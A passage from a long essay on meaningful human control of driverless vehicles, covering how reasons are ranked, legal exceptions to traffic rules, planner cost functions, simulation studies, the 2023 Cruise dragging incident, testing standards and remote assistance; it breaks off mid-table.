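Rule 1 excludes the passenger's wish because that wish conflicts with every other reason on the list. The cyclist's intention does not conflict with any more distal reason, so rule 2 selects it. The taxi therefore drives on without braking, as the firefighter and the law also require. The passenger can get out at the next legal stopping place.

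With the priorities reversed, the taxi responds to a distal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more proximal one. The passenger's wish then overrides every other reason, so the taxi brakes illegally in front of the cyclist and blocks the firefighter's street.

No sensible designer would choose that policy, but a milder one has some appeal. On a quiet night, the passenger's wish might outrank the ban on stopping but still give way to the cyclist's safety. Deciding which distal reasons may be overridden, and when, takes a moral judgement that the scale does not provide. Even the order of the passenger and the cyclist on the scale is debatable, since both want something within the next few seconds. If they swap places on it, the reversed procedure keeps the taxi moving.

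The original procedure also has a gap. Suppose the cyclist has turned off and smoke is filling the taxi, so that protecting life now requires a stop. Rule 1 still rejects the passenger's wish to stop, because it conflicts with the more distal ban on stopping. It also rejects the ban and the firefighter's signal, because both conflict with protecting life. Only the value of protecting life is left, and that does not specify a manoeuvre. The obvious repair is to add that a rejected reason can no longer rule out others. The passenger's wish then survives, and the taxi stops.

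### What people want and what they have reason to do

In all these versions, the passenger's wish counts as a reason simply because she has it. The philosopher Veluwenkamp (2022), also at Delft, objects that "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, which one influential view takes to be a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, whether or not anyone has noticed it. If the passenger wants to get out because she mistakes the building outside for her hotel, she has a motivating reason to get out there but no normative one. People can also know all the facts but misjudge what those facts give them reason to do.

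This distinction is separate from the one between proximal and distal reasons, because someone can be mistaken about a single turn or about a ten-year plan.

Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition, which requires a vehicle's behaviour to vary with human reasons, must concern normative reasons. The Delft account owes much of its plausibility to theories of responsibility that say a drug addict with an irresistible craving, like the man with agoraphobia, lacks control. Her behaviour closely follows her motivating reasons, but she cannot act on her good reasons to stop. By the same standard, a taxi that did whatever its passenger felt like would not be under meaningful control.

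The correction creates a difficulty, which Veluwenkamp sets out as an argument:

1. An account of meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in identifying that person.
3. If all reasons are the same for everyone, tracking cannot play that part.

The account is therefore incompatible with moral theories on which all reasons are the same for everyone.

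Philosophers call such shared reasons agent-neutral. A woman who visits her mother because it is *her* mother has a reason that strangers lack. If her reason is only that the visit will make somebody happy, anyone else who could create as much happiness has an equally good reason. Classical utilitarianism, on which everyone should produce as much happiness as possible, contains only agent-neutral reasons. If it is correct, the passenger, the designer and the legislator all have the same reason for the taxi to spare the cyclist, and no one can tell from the taxi's behaviour whose reason it followed. If the taxi hit the cyclist, tracking would not single out anyone to answer for it.

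Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Defenders of the Delft account can deny that all reasons are shared, which means rejecting many versions of a popular family of moral theories. They can say that tracking concerns motivating reasons, but then they lose the support of the theories of responsibility they started from. Or they can stop using tracking to assign responsibility and rely only on tracing, the condition that somebody understands the system and their own responsibility for it. Veluwenkamp finds the last option the most plausible.

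It suits driverless vehicles best because many people's reasons influence what a taxi does, so sorting those reasons by owner would rarely identify one responsible person. It can also account for a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon fails to track good reasons, but tracing still identifies the commander as the person to blame.

The difficulty lies in the second premise. If a vehicle has to follow *good* reasons, who decides which reasons are good matters more than whose reasons they are. Designers have no direct access to normative reasons. Suryana and colleagues adopt Veluwenkamp's definition, but their evidence about what vehicles should do comes from the opinions of 18 specialists, 17 of them from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. Asking people is a reasonable way to find out what they have reason to want, but the answers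 depend on who is asked.

### Sharing the street

Pedestrians and cyclists also have claims on a driverless vehicle, and they have to guess what it will do next. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids distinguished three strategies for making traffic safer when automated and ordinary cars mix. In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) extend these strategies to pedestrians and cyclists and describe the drawbacks of each.

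| Strategy | Example | Values at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Make vehicles imitate people | Exceed the speed limit where most drivers do | Safety, democracy, accountability |
| Make people behave like vehicles | Fit speed limiters and alcohol locks to ordinary cars | Autonomy, dignity, freedom, justice, privacy |
| Avoid full automation near people | Return the wheel to a driver in difficult places | Innovation, safety, productive or free time |

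Automated cars would be easier to predict if they imitated human drivers. A slow, strictly lawful car can tempt the driver behind to overtake dangerously, and a pedestrian who knows that a car will always brake may step out in front of it. But cars that imitated human drivers would also copy their offences, such as speeding, which manufacturers would in effect be legalising without a public vote.

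Changing people's behaviour avoids that problem. But for pedestrians, it might mean wearing a device that buzzes when they are about to do something risky, and the device would have to collect data on their movements. That burden would fall on people who never chose to have automated cars on their streets. Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues take the opposite approach in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a report by a European Commission expert group. They say, in a passage that Mecacci and colleagues quote, that vehicles should adapt to vulnerable road users, who should not be expected to adapt to new dangers.

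Keeping a driver for the difficult places restores human judgement, but people take over badly when they have not been paying attention. A manufacturer can then use its contracts to blame them for failing at a task few could perform. Keeping a driver would also mean giving up driverless taxis in cities, where they already carry passengers.

Mecacci and colleagues propose a fourth strategy, which starts with the question of who should control which part of the traffic system. For a zebra crossing, they rank four groups from lowest to highest: pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, people in vehicles, vehicle designers, and the road authority. As a rule, the system should respond to the lowest group whose reasons are compatible with those of every group above it. This is essentially the earlier two-rule procedure, applied to groups of people.

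When a pedestrian crosses lawfully, the cars stop for her. If a driver wants to keep going, the system takes the controls away from him. If a pedestrian loiters on the crossing to hold up traffic, her reasons conflict with those of the groups above, and priority passes to the people in the vehicles. They can honk, steer carefully around her or let the car respond as programmed. The car still must not hit her, because the road authority's concern for safety still applies.

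The example improves on the three strategies because the vehicle can defer to pedestrians without becoming helpless when one of them takes advantage of this. Mecacci and colleagues admit that putting pedestrians below vehicle users is a moral decision, since the two groups' reasons are about equally proximal. The same difficulty arises with the cyclist and the passenger in the taxi.

Their treatment of speeding is less convincing. They suggest that some speeding could be acceptable, for the sake of freedom, where it puts other values at little risk. By their own rule, though, the road authority's reasons should override a passenger's conflicting wish to exceed the limit. The authority could raise the limit on that road, but then the passenger would no longer be speeding.

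Describing pedestrians as controllers causes another problem. Mecacci and colleagues say designers should make sure that the system never responds to the reasons of people who lack the knowledge and awareness that tracing requires. A five-year-old at a zebra crossing has neither, but the car must still stop for her. It is better to say that her safety gives the designers and the road authority a reason to make the car stop, and that they, rather than the child, are in control.

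### Who may authorise a broken rule

A car that never broke a traffic rule would sometimes hit people it could have avoided. Mecacci and colleagues accept that a human driver may break a rule under three conditions. Breaking it must be necessary to avoid a substantial risk, with no reasonable legal alternative. The breach must be no more serious than the risk requires. And the driver must be able to explain her reasons to a public institution, such as a court, that can punish her if they were poor.

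Software might meet the first two conditions, but it cannot answer to a court as she can. A company that programs an exception also makes it for every car in its fleet, whereas a driver who crosses a solid line makes a single decision. Mecacci and colleagues argue that companies lack the authority to do this alone because they are not subject to public control. Their argument uses a test from the political theorist Philip Pettit, under which decisions are legitimate only if they track the interests and ideas of ordinary people.

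One answer is that the law has already authorised the exceptions that matter most. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from the American defence of necessity, which can excuse someone who broke the law to prevent a greater harm. They would let a vehicle set a traffic rule aside only when:

- it has to do so to avoid an imminent collision or make it less severe;
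- it cannot avoid the collision lawfully;
- it predicts that following the rule would do more harm;
- the breach does not violate its duty of care to another road user.

A car could then exceed the speed limit to escape an oncoming vehicle if braking would not help. It could not swerve into a cyclist to save a pedestrian, even if the pedestrian would otherwise be hurt more badly than the cyclist. Courts have approved similar exceptions for human drivers. Texas's highest criminal court held that leaving a lane is not an offence when it is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed out of the bike lane.

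The defence of necessity can fail if the defendant created the danger. D'Amato and colleagues still want a car to avoid the collision when its earlier error caused the emergency. How the car should act in the emergency is a separate question from whether its maker has a legal defence afterwards.

When no collision is imminent, they would have vehicles obey every explicit rule, including those that human drivers routinely ignore. Software may use judgement where the wording of a rule allows it, for instance by treating a double-parked van as an obstruction and crossing the centre line to pass it. A developer who thinks a rule is pointless should raise it with the regulators. One advantage of this policy is that legislators can change how the cars drive by changing the traffic code. Tracking legislators' reasons requires this responsiveness, which human drivers have never shown as reliably.

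Many specialists would find this too strict. Suryana and colleagues showed their experts a case in which an automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting and comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing the centre of the road, but the oncoming lane is empty. Only one expert, a specialist in law, said the car should stay behind. At least six others said it should overtake. Some thought following too closely would unsettle the cyclist, and others worried about frustrated drivers queueing behind. The researchers asked what the road users *would* do, and only some of the 18 experts volunteered a view on what the car *should* do, so these numbers don't show what the whole group thought.

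Safety came up as a reason both for staying back and for getting past, so ranking safety first would not settle the case. Suryana and colleagues doubt that any fixed ranking of reasons would work well, and they favour software that adapts to context.

Under the principles of D'Amato and colleagues, the car has to stay behind the bicycle, because nobody is about to crash. This is the better answer for now, since following a bicycle for a few minutes is only a small delay, and legislators can write an exception for slow cyclists if experts agree that cars should be able to pass. One of the experts believed that British law already contains such an exception. Flexible software would reach the same result sooner, but whoever wrote it would then be making the decision.

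In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) propose giving vehicles more freedom to break rules for safety, using speeding and mounting the pavement as test cases. Their proposal relies on "ethical goal functions", which Reed Mobility (2023) defines as mathematical descriptions of society's expectations. Co-author Leon Kester explains in Flinders University's *How robots can rule roads* (2021) that legislators would enact the function and vehicles would then maximise utility for road users within set boundaries. Society would review the results and change the function if necessary.

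This plan keeps the authority with elected bodies, as Mecacci and colleagues want. But few people could predict what a formula would make a car do on their street, which makes it harder to object to than a speed limit. The formula might also sacrifice one road user's safety for a larger benefit to others, which D'Amato and colleagues rule out, unless its boundaries forbade this. Legislators would probably do better to approve a short list of exceptions in ordinary language and leave engineers to turn it into software.

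When no list covers a case, a person could decide on the spot. Germany provides for a "technical supervision", a natural person whom the vehicle alerts when a manoeuvre needs their approval, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024). This could help a taxi stuck behind a fallen tree, but not one half a second from a crash, when only an exception approved in advance can apply.

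### A passenger without a steering wheel

A passenger should not be able to authorise the vehicle to break traffic rules just because she is late. She may still seem to have lost something important, since she has no steering wheel or pedals and many other people's reasons take priority over her wishes.

She loses nothing by riding in a vehicle without a steering wheel instead of an ordinary taxi. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that people who take a train, bus or taxi plan to reach a certain place but form no intentions about individual turns or speeds. Someone who gives up driving her own car loses more, including the ability to speed or to drive past an accident as John wanted to. That is a real loss of freedom, but human control of the vehicle does not depend on that freedom, because other people had good and publicly approved reasons against both speeding and driving past the accident.

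Losing the power to correct the vehicle is more serious. Five of the experts who considered the cyclist on the double yellow lines expected somebody in the car to take control and overtake. Nobody can do that in a driverless vehicle, so if the designers overlooked a reason, nobody in the car can act on it. Likewise, if a hostile pedestrian stands in front of the car at the zebra crossing, a driver can honk or steer round him, but a passenger in a driverless taxi can do only what its designers have provided for.

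A passenger in an ordinary taxi can also tell the driver that she feels ill or that someone is following her. He understands why it matters and may change the route or stop somewhere he would normally avoid. A "stop" button conveys the request without the reason. In the firefighter example, the right response depended on the reason, because the taxi should drive on if the passenger is merely impatient and stop if the cabin is filling with smoke. A passenger in a driverless taxi does not need a steering wheel, but she needs a quick way to tell the vehicle, or a person who can direct it, what is wrong.

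## Technical conditions for following human reasons on the road

A ranking of reasons affects traffic only once engineers build it into a vehicle. The third premise of the Delft argument is that people can do this well enough. The software must detect the relevant facts, give priority to the right reasons when it plans a manoeuvre, and stop the vehicle sensibly when something goes wrong. People must also be able to find out afterwards what happened, correct the software, and change the road where there are conditions the software cannot handle.

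### Recognising the facts that matter

Perception software learns from examples to label objects, and its developers often judge it by how accurate the labels are. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, question whether such narrow targets capture human reasons. In a simple error count, mistaking a plastic bag for a rock counts the same as mistaking a child for a bush. Developers can give the second mistake more weight, but they then have to decide how much more.

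Tracking requires a car to detect every school bus stop arm without detecting any that aren't there. If engineers make the detector more sensitive, the car misses fewer stop arms but more often stops in moving traffic for one that does not exist. The perception team therefore makes a moral trade-off when it sets the detector's sensitivity, before any planning takes place. Suryana (2026), in the Delft doctoral thesis *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, accordingly holds that every component, from perception to control, has to contribute to tracking.

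The car must also detect when it has left its operational design domain. A map and a clock are enough for some limits, such as a city boundary or a ban on night driving. Fog and roadworks are harder to detect. In fog, the car has to use its sensors to detect that those same sensors are performing badly. One remedy is to compare sensor range with stopping distance. At 50 km/h, with half a second's delay and firm braking, a car needs about 26 metres to stop. If fog cuts the sensor range to 20 metres, the car has to slow to about 43 km/h or stop driving. There is no such simple check for a construction zone that appeared overnight on a familiar road.

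A domain defined only by what the car can handle may still be too wide. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose a "moral operational design domain", which also covers where a system ought to operate. They draw a comparison with a hammer, which can be used as a weapon but should not be. Such a domain could, for example, exclude driverless cars from school bus routes at certain hours. This limit is technically easy to follow because the car needs only the time and its position, and does not have to recognise every bus.

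### Writing reasons as rules and costs

Planning software typically generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and picks one. Engineers can build a reason into that choice as a constraint, which rules paths out, or as a penalty, which lowers their ranking.

Traffic rules work well as constraints, which engineers can write in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. For instance, a rule could require that whenever a signalling school bus is ahead, the car stops before reaching it and stays stopped until the signals end. A program can check each candidate path against this rule, and recorded trips later. The planner could then not trade the rule off against clearing the road, though a perception error could still cause the car to break it.

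Many rules are hard to write as constraints because they contain words such as "reasonable" or "safe", which someone has to replace with numbers. Constraints can also leave no permitted path, as when a fallen tree blocks the lane and the vehicle may not cross the solid centre line. Engineers must therefore rank the constraints or write exceptions to them in advance.

Costs avoid the deadlock because they allow trade-offs. The following cost function is illustrative, with invented numbers, for a car behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line:

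cost = seconds of delay + 10 × metres missing from a 1.5-metre gap + *p* × seconds spent over the line

| Manoeuvre | Delay | Missing gap | Time over line | Cost if *p* = 2 | Cost if *p* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 17 s | 0 m | 0 s | 17 | 17 |
| Squeeze past in lane | 2 s | 1 m | 0 s | 12 | 12 |
| Pass wide | 2 s | 0 m | 4 s | 10 | 42 |

When *p* is 2, the car passes wide and breaks the law. If an engineer raises *p* to 10 to stop the car from crossing the line, it squeezes past the cyclist instead. Raising the penalty for each missing metre of clearance from 10 to 30 keeps the car behind the bicycle, but only while the expected delay is under 32 seconds. Beyond that, squeezing past again has the lowest total penalty.

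If endangering the cyclist carries only a finite penalty, a long enough delay can outweigh it. A minimum gap should therefore be a constraint, and penalties should be used for reasons that people are willing to trade, such as comfort and punctuality.

### A simulated car that learns to overtake

In *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, Calvert and Mecacci (2020) made one of the first attempts to quantify the whole Delft theory. They simulated 200 encounters between a level 4 car and a cyclist, with up to 60 seconds for the car to pass each time. The cyclist rode at 4 metres per second and weaved from side to side, partly at random. The car's preferred speed was 12 metres per second. The lane was 1.2 metres wider than the car and bicycle combined.

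The model represented tracking by two reasons, safety and promptness, and gave each a score. The safety score rose with the car's distance from the cyclist and from the centre line, and fell with the car's speed. The promptness score fell the longer the car took to pass. Tracing was the product of the car's "knowledge", which grew with every encounter, and its "capacity", which fell when encounters went badly. The model added tracking and tracing to get the total for meaningful human control. The car pulled out when twice the product of its knowledge, its capacity and the safety score exceeded the promptness score.

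Sometimes the cyclist swerved into the car's path while it was passing, and the gap shrank to zero. Each time, the model recorded a bad experience and added one centimetre to the car's target distance. Over the 200 encounters, bad experiences became rarer, the car passed sooner, and the control score rose.

The simulation shows that software can adjust its behaviour to two competing reasons. As evidence of growing human control it is weak, for several reasons that lie in the model itself:

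- Knowledge grows with the number of encounters, however they go, so part of the rise in the score is built in.
- Because the promptness score falls during a wait, the car accepts less and less safety the longer it has been stuck.
- Once it has pulled out, it completes the manoeuvre without checking again, so it cannot respond to a swerve at the moment when responding matters most.
- Tracking and tracing are added together, so a high value for one can make up for a low value for the other, although the theory treats both as necessary.

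With the printed parameter values, the safety formula also gives zero at the car's normal speed, so the program presumably scaled distance or speed differently. Calvert and Mecacci describe many of their choices as arbitrary and offer the case as a demonstration. They left out laws, norms and social values as too complex to model. These are distal reasons, which a driverless car depends on most because it has no driver to supply proximal ones.

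### Scoring manoeuvres by several people's reasons

Suryana's thesis reintroduces the law. It scores how well the car's behaviour suits a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist, each from 0 to 1. The policymaker's score falls as the car moves over the centre line. The driver's falls once the car has spent more than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the bicycle. The cyclist's falls when the car is within 8 metres, and falls further if it stays there for more than 5 seconds. A supervisory program monitors the scores and triggers replanning when any of them drops below 0.7.

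In simulation, the car without this supervision stayed behind the cyclist and reached its goal in 35 seconds. With supervision, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The planner then temporarily lowered the penalty for entering the forbidden lane, and the car overtook the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds. The supervisor worked as its designers intended, without changes to the underlying controller. But the car saved those 17 seconds through an illegal manoeuvre, which the principles of D'Amato and colleagues would forbid because no collision was imminent.

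*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to a choice between four manoeuvres: passing with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind. The program averages each person's score over the whole manoeuvre, multiplies it by a weight for that person, and adds up the results. With equal weights, passing with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which manoeuvre scored highest.

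The surprising winner probably results more from the formulas than from what people have reason to want. All the scores decay at the same rate of 0.2, per metre or per second, so one second of impatience lowers the driver's score by the same fraction as one metre over the line lowers the policymaker's. The oncoming lane in the simulation was only 3.5 metres wide, so the policymaker's score could not fall below about 0.5 however long the car stayed on the wrong side. The driver's score could fall almost to zero because the seconds kept adding up. The cyclist's score also barely differs between a dangerous pass and a considerate one. With the thesis's 8-metre threshold, the distance component of that score is 0.22 when the car is half a metre away and 0.27 at one and a half metres.

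To stop designers from ignoring anyone, Suryana and colleagues multiply the total by a "balance" factor, which is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when any person's weight is zero. This penalises a designer for choosing lopsided weights, but it does not protect the cyclist on the road. The factor depends only on the weights, so for a given set of weights it scales the scores of all four manoeuvres equally and cannot change which one scores highest.

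These faults can be fixed, and they are easy to find because the assumptions are written down. A conventional planner may contain equally odd trade-offs that nobody outside the company can inspect. Suryana says the formulas need calibrating against experiments, regulators could not yet use the scores directly, and a police officer may see crossing a solid line as a yes-or-no matter. Treating the line and a minimum gap as constraints, and scoring only the paths that satisfy them, would remove the worst results.

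### Models that learn to drive from examples

A hand-written cost function requires a planner that engineers can edit. In an end-to-end driving model, one neural network, or a few trained together, turns camera images into a path. The model's trade-offs, such as when to cross a line, are encoded in millions of learned parameters rather than in penalties that engineers write down. Developers change these parameters by changing the training data or the way they score the model's output.

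Recordings of driving contain little information about the driver's reasons. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out that each recorded scene contains only the path the driver took, with no assessment of the alternatives. If the driver stayed behind a cyclist, the recording does not show whether overtaking would have been dangerous, illegal or merely unnecessary. To assess the alternatives, the paper's method generates other paths for the same scene, simulates them, and gives each one six separate scores and a total. The trained model then chooses among 64 candidate paths, each covering four seconds.

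The model in *Driving on Registers* (2026) predicts six sub-scores for each path, and its developers can adjust its behaviour by changing the weight of each one. A version that predicted only the total could not be adjusted this way and also drove slightly worse, scoring 88.2 on a standard benchmark where the full model scored 90.0. In this case at least, developers did not have to give up performance to be able to set the model's priorities. They can give collisions more weight, but they cannot easily find out why the model predicted that a particular path would be free of them.

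Learned scoring can also match human choices better than simple rules do. *Improving While Deployed* (2026), which trains a model on occasions when people took over from it, compares several methods for picking the path closest to an expert's driving from a set of 133. Over six seconds, the learned scorer's choice was on average 1.56 metres from the expert's path, against 3.76 metres for a rule-based method and 5 metres for a random pick. The best available path was 0.33 metres away. Closeness to an expert's path is still an indirect measure of tracking, because a path can be close for the wrong reason, and even a path one metre away can pass a child on the wrong side.

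Another approach is to ask people to judge possible paths. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of rare and difficult situations, trained raters scored three paths in each scene from 0 to 10 on five dimensions. This comes closer to recording reasons, but the raters could see what the other road users did next. One dimension, efficiency, penalises hesitation and overreaction to irrelevant road users. A car that slows beside parked vehicles outside a school may therefore look overcautious to a rater who knows that no child ran out. Raters would need to judge at least some scenes without knowing the outcome.

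For human reasons that must not be overridden, the safest design is probably a learned model that proposes paths and a separate program that rejects any path that breaks a written rule. Changes in the law can then be written into that program. The program still depends on perception, though, and if it and the planner rely on the same perception network, one error can cause both to fail.

### Stopping for the right reasons

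A level 4 vehicle that cannot continue must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The safest place to stop depends on the circumstances. A car with a failed sensor should usually leave the traffic lane. One that has stalled on a railway crossing should move if it can, and one with a person underneath it must stay where it is.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, got this wrong in San Francisco. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the two companies, the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the vehicle's data, and Cruise published their findings in January 2024.

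The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan in the next lane had just crossed Market Street into Fifth Street. A woman was crossing Fifth Street against the signal, and the Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car was travelling at about 19 mph and had barely slowed when it struck her. It ran over her and stopped.

The car then started moving again because its software had classified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to pull out of traffic after one. It drove about 20 feet with the woman trapped beneath it, reaching more than 7 mph, before its final stop. She survived with serious injuries. One of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would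 have known that an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

Better perception could have prevented the dragging, but so could a better rule for acting under uncertainty. There is good reason to pull over after a side impact, since a stationary car in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But the software pulled over without first establishing that moving was safe. Suppose that dragging a person is a thousand times worse than blocking a lane. The car should then move only if its software puts the probability that nobody is underneath above 99.9%. That estimate will rarely be so high after an impact whose cause the software cannot fully determine. The following month, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that they would remain stationary after such a collision.

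Calvert and colleagues report a similar concern from shipping. Researchers who reviewed 100 accidents judged that unmanned ships would run aground less often, but that groundings and fires would do more damage with nobody on board to deal with them. The same may be true on the road, where removing the driver can reduce crashes but leaves nobody to get out and look under the car after one.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. In that meeting and others with officials, Cruise's representatives tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the car drag the woman. The representatives knew about the dragging but did not mention it. Cruise's first written crash report to NHTSA also left it out. On 24 October California suspended the company's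 driverless permits. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an adversarial attitude towards officials, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive the regulators.

### Reconstructing a decision

Exponent could explain the crash because the car had recorded its camera footage and how its software interpreted the impact. With video alone, investigators would have known that the car moved off but not why. A useful record therefore has to include the objects the software detected, the paths it considered, the scores or rules it used to choose between them, any messages from remote staff, and the software version.

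With such a record, engineers can test tracking directly by replaying a trip in simulation, changing one fact, and checking whether the car's behaviour changes as it should. If the car stopped behind a school bus, they can retract the bus's stop arm and check that the car drives on, or keep the arm extended and add a reason to hurry. This distinguishes a car that stopped for the children from one that stopped because the lane ahead was blocked.

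Suryana and colleagues propose using their scores in two ways. An inspector can check whether a manoeuvre follows from the priorities a company has declared, or start from the manoeuvre and work out which priorities could have produced it. The first method is more informative, because many different priorities would produce the same behaviour. In the illustrative cost function, for example, an inspector who sees a car pass wide can infer only that its penalty for crossing the line is below 2.5 per second. Regulators therefore need the declared priorities as well as the recordings.

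Suryana suggests that large general-purpose AI models could propose explanations in ordinary language for a vehicle's actions, but warns that the models' internal processes do not necessarily reflect human reasons. A fluent explanation that the car yielded to a pedestrian is worth little unless the car behaves differently when the scene is replayed with the pedestrian changed.

Behavioural data provide only partial evidence of human control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports a simulator experiment in which people supervised a partially automated car that failed, without warning, to detect a motorcyclist and would have hit him unless they intervened. Suryana's thesis concludes from its simulator work that steering forces and reaction times can show whether a car is following a driver's reasons at a given moment, but not whether she feels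 responsible. Likewise, a driverless fleet's logs may show that a car failed to respond to a reason without showing whether anyone at the company understood that this could happen.

### Updating a vehicle when reasons change

A vehicle that follows human reasons today may fail to do so next year, because laws, streets and expectations change. Calvert and colleagues describe two ways to adapt to such changes. In "implicit proximal updating", the driver or the driving system learns from events on the road, for example by keeping a longer distance after a near miss. In "explicit distal updating", designers or public authorities deliberately change the software, the rules or a driver's training.

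The slower, deliberate correction of a design can start inside the company or outside it. In 2021 Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television and internet programmes on the dashboard while moving. It reported the problem to the regulator and recalled the cars. Tesla had let people play video games on its dashboard screens while driving, and locked the games only after press criticism and a federal investigation. No occupant of a driverless vehicle can compensate for a bad design, so people outside the company need the means to press for corrections.

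Learning on the road is faster and more dangerous. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, assumes that a vehicle run by AI will learn to follow human reasons better over time. But it may also learn to follow them worse, for example by copying local drivers who speed. Each car could come to behave differently from the version that engineers tested. Unrestricted learning from experience would also endanger people, as in Calvert and Mecacci's simulation with cyclists, where the car became more careful only after manoeuvres that could have killed somebody.

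A fleet operator can avoid much of this by collecting experience from all its cars, retraining the software centrally and testing it before release. What the cars learn then takes effect through deliberate updates. Individual cars can still become more cautious on their own, for example by leaving longer gaps for the rest of a trip after skidding on wet leaves.

Testing before release does not guarantee improvement, as the school bus failures showed. While operators look for a proper fix, they can more quickly shrink the operational design domain. Waymo stopped its paid freeway rides in November 2026 without first having to work out how its cars should handle every construction zone. Such a restriction is one of the most dependable forms of control people have, because they can impose it before they understand the fault.

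Calvert and colleagues also recommend a buffer between the software's reasons and the human reasons it is meant to match. A driverless car could, for example, leave a wider gap or drive more slowly than its designers think necessary. A buffer helps when the software underestimates how much room a cyclist wants, but does little when it fails to detect the cyclist.

### Changing the road instead of the vehicle

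Some conflicts between reasons exist only because of how a road is built. If the cyclist had a separate path, there would be no conflict between keeping her comfortable, staying on the correct side of the solid line and getting the car's passenger to a meeting on time.

Automated metros take this approach by running on tracks separated from other traffic and people, with double doors between platform and train to protect boarding passengers. The trains therefore do not have to interpret a pedestrian's intentions. Calvert and colleagues count 64 fully automated metros in 42 cities in 2018, with 1,026 kilometres of line. Copenhagen's has run without drivers since 2002, and around the clock since 2009. Calvert and colleagues know of no major accident caused primarily by a failure of the automation, although they note that operators do not systematically collect data on minor incidents. Control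 rooms also monitor the lines continuously, so this record does not show that separation alone is enough.

Few cities could rebuild their streets to that standard, and a lane reserved for driverless cars takes space from other road users. If the space comes from a pavement or a cycle lane, the people who gain least from automation lose it. Separation makes most sense on a few busy routes, or where it also protects cyclists from ordinary drivers.

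Cheaper changes can make the relevant facts easier to detect. A school bus could transmit a radio signal whenever its stop arm is out, and road crews could enter a closure in a shared digital map before they put out the cones. Both measures would give cars a source of information independent of their cameras, and would let a road authority influence every company's cars at once. But a transmitter may break or a crew may forget, so cars must still be able to recognise a bus or a cone without a signal or map entry.

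### How much tracking is enough

No test can show that a vehicle tracks every relevant human reason, because nobody can list all the circumstances in which it might have to. The interviews by Suryana and colleagues produced 13 kinds of reason, which give 78 pairs that could conflict, even before the weather, the road or the people involved vary. Testers can check only reasons that someone has thought of, and each new software release may invalidate earlier results. One of the propositions printed with Suryana's thesis is that nobody will ever hear it said that a system is fully under meaningful human control.

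Testing can put an upper limit on the estimated rate of a known kind of failure. If a fleet completes *n* independent tests of the same kind without failing, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 divided by *n*. After 3,000 faultless encounters with school buses, the rate is probably below one in 1,000. A fleet that meets 3,000 school buses a week could still pass up to three of them illegally each week on average. The calculation also assumes that future encounters resemble the tested ones, which may not be true in a new city or after a new software release.

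The Delft theory does not set a minimum level of control. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that how much control a person needs in order to be responsible depends on further philosophical, cultural and social questions. In Suryana's simulations, 0.7 is the threshold for triggering a new plan, and no experiment has shown that people would start objecting to a car when its score fell below that number.

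A better starting point is the "competent and careful" human driver, the benchmark in the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's guidelines. This is a stricter standard than average human driving, since many drivers pass stopped school buses. But the guidelines apply it to emergencies such as a car cutting in, where, as Suryana and colleagues point out, everyone benefits if the vehicle avoids a crash. It is less useful when the cyclist's and passenger's interests differ.

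A workable standard would therefore set a separate threshold for each important reason, based on the harm that ignoring it could do. A single average across reasons would let punctual arrivals make up for endangering a child. For the most serious reasons, the operator should have to show both a low failure rate in tests and that it would detect a failure quickly and could restrict the fleet before the failure was repeated many times. The second requirement is needed because every car in the fleet runs the same software and may make the same mistake. Under this standard, people can make the third premise true for particular reasons on particular roads, but they would have to check again for each new software release or new city.

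## Remote staff and whether they put a human back in the loop

Driverless taxis depend on remote workers. When the software cannot interpret a situation, it can send a question to a worker, who may be in another state or on another continent. If these workers were driving or supervising the cars, the taxi services of 2026 would not be fully automated, and their record would be poor evidence about vehicles that nobody drives.

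### Driving, assisting and monitoring from a distance

*Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the safety engineer Koopman, lists several kinds of remote work that an industry safety consortium distinguishes. Three of them are relevant to control.

| | Who has operational control | Who starts the contact | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | The remote person | Usually the vehicle or a passenger, by asking for help | The vehicle loses its driver and has to stop by itself |
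| Remote assistance | The driving system | The vehicle | The vehicle drives on, waits or pulls over without advice |
| Fleet monitoring | The driving system | The staff, who watch the vehicles | The staff lose sight of the vehicle |

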